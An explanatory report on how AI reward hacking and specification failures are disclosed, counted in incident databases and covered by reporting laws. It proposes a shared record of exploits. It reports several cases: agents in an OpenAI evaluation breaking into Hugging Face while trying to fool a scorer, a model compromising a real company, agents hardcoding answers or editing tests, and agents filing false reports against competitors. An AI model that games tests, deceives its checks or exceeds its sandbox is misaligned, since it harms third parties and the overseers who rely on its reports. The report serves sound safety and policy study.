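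Wijk and colleagues did quote it. They spent a combined six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they were free to say whether it had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. Their investigation was unusually open, but it didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so it doesn't show how often training had produced similar behavior.

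### Reasons for keeping details private

OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about the missing prompt, so its reasons are unknown. Developers have some sensible reasons to withhold details, most obviously trade secrecy. Reflection describes the tasks it bought from outside suppliers as high-quality, difficult and expensive. If it published them in full, competitors could train on them for free and see which skills the company was working on.

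This is a good reason to keep most tasks private, but a weak one for withholding every count and description. Reflection released Beam publicly and explained its task filters in detail, including the length limit for search answers. A competitor would probably gain no more from knowing how many attempts the judge had flagged than from these disclosures. The headings of Reflection's taxonomy of reward hacks would also reveal little.

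Developers may withhold counts of reward hacks more to protect their reputations than to protect trade secrets. A company that searches carefully will find more hacks and could look worse than one that barely searches. Publishing the detection method with the count would help, although journalists would probably still favor the company with the lower count.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold details, because details of an unrepaired weakness can help attackers, and the agents in the July incident also entered the systems of third parties other than Hugging Face. But this reason no longer applies once everyone affected has fixed the problem. Hugging Face published its technical account, including code, 13 days after its first disclosure.

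Publishing a test can also ruin it, because later models may learn the solutions in training or find them through web searches, as Poolside discovered. Reflection had to block data sets, papers, blogs and other pages that contained answers to its search tasks. METR's release of three tasks is a reasonable compromise. It shows readers what the cheating looked like and keeps the remaining tasks usable, though three examples are too few for outsiders to check how often models cheated.

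Contamination is less of a concern for tasks that a developer has already discarded. Reflection removed tasks after Beam hacked them, and publishing a few of those could illustrate the exploits without spoiling a test. But a supplier's contract might forbid publication, and Reflection repaired some professional tasks and returned them to training.

Developers could also give outside investigators confidential access. After the July incident, METR called for investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts and search training data for similar incidents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Investigators could then count the incidents without exposing any tasks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants to go further, with a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers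 asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These records would give the public much better evidence, but companies would first need a way to remove passwords, personal data and details of unrepaired weaknesses.

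## Do incident databases and reporting laws cover these failures?

Several public databases collect reports of AI failures, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some developers to report serious incidents. Most of these schemes define incidents in terms of harm, so they usually won't cover a reward hack that a team patches before it affects anyone outside. No government yet requires the full publication that Delangue wants.

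### Three databases

Human editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) write a short record of each event and attach public sources. Its *About* page describes it as a repository for failures of systems "deployed to the real world", modelled on accident records in transport. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

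The AIID accepts near misses, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. Atherton and McGregor also exclude, by default, benchmark failures and model errors that "remain inside testing". Hazards that have not yet led to a harmful event go in a separate category, called issues. For example, a paper might show that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack.

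*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* counted over 750 incidents in 2024. By early September 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1677, but the numbering only roughly tracks the total because editors sometimes merge records. Growth also depends on where the editors look. Atherton (2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) describes working backward through local news from Kosovo after noticing manipulated election videos. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as rates.

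The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a wider scope than the AIID because it includes controversies, which can arise over a system that has not hurt anyone. However, its records have been less detailed. *Why We Need to Know More* compares the two and shows that the AIAAIC recorded only a year for the date and an operator for the responsible party, while the AIID had start and end dates and separate fields for the developer and the responsible party.

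The third database is almost entirely automated and belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and events that are neither. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, to disruption of critical infrastructure, or to violations of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

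As written, this is the broadest of the three definitions. It includes development, so a laboratory failure can qualify, and a near miss can count as a hazard. In November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries. Those listed as hazards included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts. But the monitor takes its events from the news, so it can't include an exploit that no journalist has covered, however dangerous it was.

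### Entries on reward hacking

The AI Incident Database has one clear entry on a faulty reward function in training, *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, which covers the boat race. Its only source is OpenAI's own blog post. The entry names OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the harmed party, though it is hard to see what harm OpenAI suffered. Under the current guide, an editor would probably exclude the race as a benchmark failure that stayed inside testing. The entry may still be there because Atherton and McGregor apply their rules mainly to new and actively revised records.

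Reward hacking also comes up in a classification of 988 AIID incidents, where it is one of the causes listed under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows totals only for the five largest subcategories, and this isn't one of them, but the other totals set a ceiling. The broader category of AI failures and limitations has 261 incidents, and 253 of those are in the subcategory for lack of capability or robustness. At most

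261 − 253 = 8

incidents are left for the remaining four subcategories combined. The boat race and GPT-4's CAPTCHA lie are both in the relevant one, so it has between two and eight incidents, or less than 1 percent of the total.

The same classification places 22 of the 988 incidents (about 2 percent) before deployment. A language model assigned these labels, and the MIT AI Risk Repository recommends treating the patterns as indicative. One apparent error is the boat race, which is labeled "post-deployment" although the agent was playing in an OpenAI experiment.

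An older classification of AI incidents can't be used to count reward hacks because its "Specification" category is too broad. Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examined about 100 early incidents and listed "Specification" as a cause of 45 of them. AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines this as any behavior that did not align with the true intentions of a designer or operator, which covers much more than scoring well on a flawed objective.

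Some recent entries in the AI Incident Database began in tests, including the Hugging Face break-in (Incident 1604). In Incident 1629, according to the database, an Anthropic research model failed to reach the fictional target of a cybersecurity evaluation, scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and compromised a real company's application. It stopped after recognizing that the target was real. Editors accepted both cases because the effects had spread beyond the test.

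The OECD monitor has at least six relevant entries, but they cover only three stories. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates Reward Hacking and Obfuscated Cheating in Advanced AI Systems* (2025) summarizes news about OpenAI's research on models that cheat and hide their intentions. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) covers an experiment in which Claude agents found ways to hack the reward. In both cases, the developer had published the research and journalists had reported on it.

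The other four entries are all about the Hugging Face break-in. They are the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (July 21, 2026); *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (July 25, 2026); *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (July 26, 2026); and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (July 28, 2026). The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The summaries are also inconsistent. The July 26 entry dates the break-in to July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for it.

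The AI Incident Database, by contrast, has a single record, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, with 12 sources attached. The editor added dated notes as more information came out, including a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published in September. A record like this is much more useful for studying a particular failure than four short summaries.

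### Three reporting laws

Incident databases rely on information that is already public, whereas a law can force a developer to reveal what only its staff know. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which California defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices.

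| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" for general-purpose models; usually 15 days for high-risk systems, and less for deaths or disrupted infrastructure |
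| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for high-risk systems |
| What becomes public | An annual summary, anonymized and aggregated, starting in 2027 | Annual reports from the office | No requirement to publish individual reports |
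| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 |

The Act originally set the EU's other duty to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. The start date doesn't affect the three cases below, since none involved a high-risk system.

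SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) when this results in death or injury. The second is losing control of a model when this causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

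The fourth kind does not require that anyone was harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Of all the provisions in these laws, this one comes closest to covering reward hacks found in training. But it excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, and few reward hacks would demonstrate such a risk.

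Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that made its text closely follow California's. The version that the legislature passed that June was broader, and included a frontier model acting without a user's request if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the EU definition, under which a serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike California, the EU does not require 50 victims, but it has no equivalent of California's fourth category, so a near miss doesn't count.

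More laws may follow. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, Australia's prime minister announced in November 2026 that a new regulator will require rapid incident reporting, according to the OECD monitor.

### Three cases against six definitions

The table applies each definition to the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regrow, the tokamak controller that strained its machine, and the break-in at Hugging Face. The first two happened before these laws existed, but the table applies the definitions as if the laws had been in force.

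| Scheme | StarCraft shields | Tokamak controller | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No | Borderline; more likely an issue | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very likely |
| OECD monitor | No | A hazard by definition, but unlikely to be picked up | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | No | Arguable |
| RAISE Act | No | No | Arguable, had it been in force |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Arguable |

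The StarCraft exploit does not meet the criteria of any of these databases or laws because it damaged only things inside the game. Another team that copied the reward might lose a few weeks of work, but the AI Incident Database excludes such ordinary inconvenience. The agents were also far too small to count as frontier models.

The tokamak is harder to classify. The physicists who asked the team to stop using those coils were in a similar position to the worker who cuts the robot's power. But Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that "could readily have produced harm", whereas the physicists were afraid that something would break eventually, so an editor could reasonably file the case as an issue.

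The tokamak case counts as a hazard under the OECD's definition because the reactor could have been damaged, but the OECD's monitor draws on news reports, and Riedmiller told the story on a podcast. The laws wouldn't apply because nobody was hurt and the controller was not a frontier model. The EU also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the tokamak is in Lausanne, Switzerland, outside the EU. Both older cases are a poor fit for the AIAAIC because neither seems to have caused a public controversy.

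The Hugging Face break-in easily qualifies for the AIID and the OECD monitor, because the agents got into another company's systems. Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

It is less clear whether California's law covers the break-in. Nobody died, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents aimed to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception may not apply. But it is debatable whether a scorer is one of the developer's "controls", and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the break-in did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days to report it after discovering it on July 20, and it went public after one day. The same doubts would arise under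 New York's law.

Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to report depends mainly on whether the harm to Hugging Face's property was serious. The Act also exempts testing before a model's release, and the AIID lists both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol among the systems involved. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

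### Why the thresholds depend on harm

Developers test their systems to catch failures before they do damage. When testing succeeds, there is no victim to complain and no event for a journalist to cover, and laws based on injuries don't apply. In the AIID's terms, a team that catches its own reward hack resembles the robot that shuts itself down, because an internal safeguard has worked as intended. So as a developer's testing improves, fewer of its failures qualify for the database or fall under such laws.

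The people who designed these schemes had good reasons for using harm as the criterion. The AIID exists to make harmful events less likely to recur, so its editors look for harmful events. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) likewise starts from the distinction between actual and potential harm. A threshold also keeps the volume manageable, since a database that accepted every discarded reward function would soon be unusable. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against admitting only severe injuries and against admitting every software defect.

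Harm is also easier for outsiders to establish than a specification failure. A court or a journalist can confirm that a car hit someone, but often only the designers can say whether an agent's behavior was an exploit. This matters even more for a law that punishes companies for failing to report. A company can usually tell whether somebody has died, but two engineers might disagree in good faith about whether a strange solution was a specification failure.

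These reasons don't rule out a lower threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't, and points out that incident reports can reveal new risks and help people judge whether safety measures work. That definition would probably include the tokamak controller. It would leave out the StarCraft exploit, which could mislead another research team but posed no risk of injury.

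Reporting a failure only after it causes harm can also be too late. When OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' message board in late May, the AIID would probably have treated it as something that remained inside testing, there was no news story for the OECD monitor to pick up, and the EU's definition required harm that had not yet happened. Only California's fourth category might have applied. A report would then have been due by mid-June, but it would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law.

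## What would a record of specification failures need?

Current databases and reporting laws leave out nearly every exploit that a team patches in the laboratory. A separate record would take time and money to keep, so it should help later teams, most obviously by helping them avoid exploits that somebody has already found. There is good evidence that exploits recur.

### Exploits that came back

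Lehman and colleagues describe a 2015 project in which Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. The team used simulated evolution to find the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. The robot walked even with no foot ever touching the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible, by flipping onto its back and using its elbows.

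In 2024 Batra and colleagues published a search for varied gaits for a simulated humanoid, sorting them by how long each foot touched the ground. Simulations like this normally end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, but the team removed that rule to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The team told Dharna and colleagues that they had thought a foot contact time of zero was unreachable.

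Lehman and colleagues' public collection had included the elbow-walking robot since 2018, but Batra and colleagues were still surprised later. Knowing about it might not have changed their experiment, since they were looking for unusual gaits.

Other repeats are more troublesome. The textbook robot that brings in dirt to clean, the boat that hit targets as they reappeared, and the StarCraft agents that let shields grow back all earned reward for removing something that can come back. OpenAI had described the boat on its blog just over two years before the StarCraft benchmark came out, but someone designing a reward for StarCraft battles would have had little reason to read about it.

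Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before, so that it would explore. The agent left the starting room but then stayed in the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing slightly different screens. Researchers had called this kind of failure the "noisy TV" problem since at least 2017. Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen.

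An older case dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They also differed greatly from one another, which was suspicious for such a hard problem. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, then checked the simulator. Some solutions produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The score rewarded low stress on the plane and pilot, and a force of zero counted as no stress. Krakovna's list includes both this case and the simulated cheetah from 2021 that spun until its numbers overflowed.

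A record seems more likely to help researchers diagnose such repeats than prevent them. A researcher who sees strange behavior can search the record for it, whereas prevention requires reading the right entry before training starts and recognizing that it applies to a different-looking task. Feldt's clues, solutions that come too early and have little in common, could help somebody who has never worked on aircraft. Prevention is more plausible when teams share an environment, because anyone who trains agents on an unpatched copy of a benchmark faces the same loophole.

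Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating the Hungry Thirsty study with a task that has a known loophole and giving half of the participants a set of old failures. They could then compare how many people in each group initially miss the loophole and how long they take to find it.

Feldt's case also gave him a research idea that no search tool would have provided. If evolution could find an error he had missed, engineers could use it to find errors on purpose. He developed this idea into work on testing software and refining requirements, which others later recognized as important for search-based software engineering. A record would give other researchers the chance to find similar ideas in failures that were only a nuisance to the people who patched them.

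### Reward Reports and flaw reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating for as long as a system is in use. The document's six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the objective, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and plans for maintenance. The last section includes a changelog of each update and the reason for it. Designers also name events that should trigger a new review, such as a safety measure crossing a set limit. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) calls this ability to change over time the document's most important feature.

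In the "known failure modes" field, designers describe earlier cases of reward hacking "in the domain at stake" and explain how their system avoids them. In another field, they explain how they engineered the reward and say whether they tuned it to produce a particular behavior. The StarCraft team could have described the shield exploit in either field.

But the template is mainly for deployed systems. Its changelog covers lessons from "observing and maintaining the deployed system", so a team could fill it in honestly and omit everything it had patched before release. Each report also covers a single system, such as Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 or the game-playing system MuZero. Someone who wanted every known case of a reward that grows back would have to read them all, although Gilbert and colleagues do keep their reports in one public repository.

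Proposals for reporting AI flaws borrow from software security. A person who finds a software vulnerability tells the vendor privately, and the details become public after the vendor has had time to fix it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a similar process for flaws in machine-learning models. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a more detailed plan, which has 34 authors. Under this plan, an outside researcher would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, the researcher would also say how often they appear. A coordination center would then send the report to every company affected and publish it after a delay. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who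 followed the rules.

The same group has since built a reporting tool. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing systems and found that their forms required from 4 to 20 answers. Only three systems let people report anonymously. They also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Their own form has six required fields, adds other questions only where relevant, and can send one report to several developers and databases.

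These schemes help outsiders report flaws in somebody else's deployed system, where the outsider may fear a lawsuit or not know whom to contact. A researcher who finds a loophole in their own reward has neither problem, and can patch it without telling anyone. The schemes fit public benchmarks better. The leaked solutions that Poolside found affected everybody who used those benchmarks, so a single report sent to many recipients would have been useful.

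### Letting agents report broken tests

Reward hacking is a small part of a Reward Report, and flaw forms cover it only because they are so broad. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment that studied it directly. Eight models from five developers worked on nine programming problems with defective tests. Some tests rejected valid solutions, and others contained wrong data. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or edited the test files.

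Gomez compared five conditions. In two, agents had a tool for sending a structured report about the tests to an independent authority. In two, a written policy prohibited hardcoding and editing the tests. Each model tried each problem five times per condition, for 1,800 runs in total.

| What the agents had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| A short instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
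| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models, one of which had cheated more often than at baseline when it had only the tool or only the policy. The combination did not measurably change how many problems the models solved.

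Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them identified the real defect. However, every problem in those runs had a defect. Gomez also tried nine problems with sound tests, but only in the baseline condition, where agents had no reporting tool. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a developer should expect. Agents also used the tool in only 21 percent of the runs where they had it.

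The agents often had more information than they reported. In 797 of the 1,800 runs, the agent's visible reasoning or code comments raised a concern about the tests, but only 213 final answers mentioned one. In runs where agents had the tool, a monitor that read their reasoning identified the defect in 275, and the reports identified it in another 73. Research teams that patch an exploit and leave it out of the paper are in a similar position, because somebody knows about the problem but recording it isn't part of the normal routine.

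The tool may have had less effect than the table suggests. Its instructions included the advice that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so Gomez couldn't separate the tool's effect from that of the advice. All nine problems came from one benchmark. Gomez also left out six models that had cheated in less than 8 percent of baseline runs, so the results apply to models that cheat fairly often.

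According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. This reward would be another proxy. An agent could learn to call a task broken just because it was difficult, so people would have to check at least a sample of the reports. Agents might also file false reports for other reasons. Gomez cites an experiment by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents used false reports to get rid of competitors.

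A report based on a mistake can still be useful. The Hugging Face break-in went on for days partly because the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answer. Gomez suggests that someone who read a report of this belief could have corrected it.

### How aviation collects mistakes

People can lose a license or a job for reporting a mistake, and US aviation has 50 years of experience in persuading them to report anyway. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That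 airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

A shared report might well have prevented the crash, because the airport, the approach and the misunderstanding were the same both times. Exploits rarely repeat that exactly outside shared benchmarks.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA has run it since it opened in April 1976. NASA runs it because the FAA recognized that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

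*Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) describes how the system handles reports. A pilot, mechanic, controller or other worker describes an incident or hazard on a form and writes their name on an identification strip. Two experts read the report within three days, and NASA can alert an organization able to fix the problem. Staff match reports about the same event and remove names, companies and other identifying details. They return the strip to the reporter as proof of submission and keep no record of the reporter's identity. Many of the reports then go into a public database.

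The strip is valuable because the FAA offers limited immunity. It can still rule that a pilot broke a regulation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA also promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the system excludes. An older edition of the rules, *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, reported no breach of confidentiality in more than 30 years.

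ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually gets more than 10,000, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA says the reports contributed to changes such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for the crew during critical phases of flight. NASA is assessing its own program here, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the program has prevented.

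The aviation reports are no better for measuring rates than the collections of AI failures. The number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic reduced flying (NASA, 2021). NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to pick up weak signals and generate hypotheses, not as a "big data" system.

Several features of aviation's reporting system would suit research. A university or non-profit could host the record, as long as it did not train competing models or enforce the law. Expert readers could alert a benchmark's maintainers if its answers had leaked. A ten-day deadline for reports would help even more than it does in aviation, because researchers may otherwise wait years to describe an exploit, by which time they have forgotten the details.

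Confidentiality would be harder than in aviation. Many crews fly into Dulles, but only one team was building the StarCraft benchmark, so an anonymous entry about its shields would still identify the team. The host could remove the game's name, but the entry would then be much less useful to anyone else working with that game.

Immunity has no close equivalent for researchers, since no regulator fines them for writing a bad reward function. They might reasonably fear a worse review, so a conference could tell reviewers not to count a disclosed and patched exploit against a paper. This would be weaker than the FAA's promise, because a reviewer could still mark the paper down and give another reason. Regulators could offer companies something closer to immunity by agreeing not to use voluntary reports against them.

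### A record with six fields

A useful entry could be much shorter than an aviation report. It would give the objective, the environment version, the exploit, how somebody noticed it, the patch, and any new exploits that followed, like those Ofria's organisms found after each repair. The objective should include both the intended outcome and the actual reward, because the failure is the gap between them. A later team needs the version to know whether the loophole is still there.

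The table fills in these fields for the StarCraft shield exploit, using Samvelyan's account in Dharna and colleagues and the published benchmark.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Win a battle. Agents shared a reward for damage to enemy health and shields, plus 10 points per kill and 200 for winning, before scaling. |
| Environment version | The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, with enemies from the Protoss race. Version, date and battle unknown. |
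| Exploit | Agents let a Protoss unit's shield grow back and damaged it again when they could have killed the unit. Frequency unknown. |
| How noticed | Unknown. |
| Patch | The team patched the exploit. Method unknown. |
| What followed | Agents also left the area they controlled and let the game's AI fight, though this may have happened earlier. A later version of the benchmark, *SMAClite*, came with a warning that total reward can exceed its intended maximum. |

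Outsiders can fill in the objective from the 2019 paper and the exploit from the 2026 account, but most of the rest depends on what the team remembers. In the week of the patch, a team member could probably have completed the whole entry in a few minutes.

The exploit field should begin with a general phrase, such as "reward for damaging something that regenerates", because someone designing a boat race would not search for "Protoss shields". The entry should also give the share of runs that showed the exploit, an idea borrowed from Longpre and Appel. It should be dated so that readers can tell a note made at the time from a recollection. The aifw repository could adopt these fields without waiting for a new organization.

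### Objections

NASA's figures give some idea of the cost. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the contract for processing reports at about $3 million a year, or about $24 for each of the roughly 126,000 aviation reports expected. NASA estimates that each report takes 30 minutes to write. A small record of AI failures would cost more per entry, but one full-time expert could handle 1,000 entries a year and spend almost two hours on each. The expense would be modest if even a few entries saved a team weeks of work, though nobody yet knows how often they would.

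Low participation is a more serious problem. Even established schemes can lose reporters. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) describes a US Air Force scheme that was on track for 543 reports in fiscal year 2025, down from 688 the year before. The best remedy is to use notes that people already write. Airlines forward about 85 percent of the aviation reports that NASA expects, so most reporters don't have to describe the same event twice. AI developers could forward entries from their changelogs, and agents could draft reports of broken tests for people to check. Even an incomplete record would help teams diagnose failures, because a team needs only one matching entry.

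The six fields don't require full tasks, training data or model weights, so an entry would reveal few trade secrets. The host could also keep it private until everyone affected had fixed the flaw. The fear of looking careless may be harder to overcome. NASA welcomed a surge in reports in 2023 as a good sign, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Outsiders might not be so generous to the only AI developer that published its exploits, so it would be better for several developers to start together.

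Expert screening can limit noise even when there are many reports. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one per 246 reports. Researchers could also screen their own reports first, submitting only exploits that would have raised a published result or that a competent colleague might repeat.

The last objection is that a public record could teach language models new exploits. Gomez cites research by Taylor and colleagues in which reward hacking carried over from one setting to unrelated ones, so training on detailed examples could do harm. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and their tool reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. The record's host could leave out working code. Some entries would have to stay private even after a patch, because fixing one benchmark doesn't protect others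 with the same weakness.

But keeping exploits secret would not stop models from finding them. The StarCraft agents found theirs by trial and error, without reading about anyone else's. Language models can do the same in training, and the people who write the graders need examples of what to look for.
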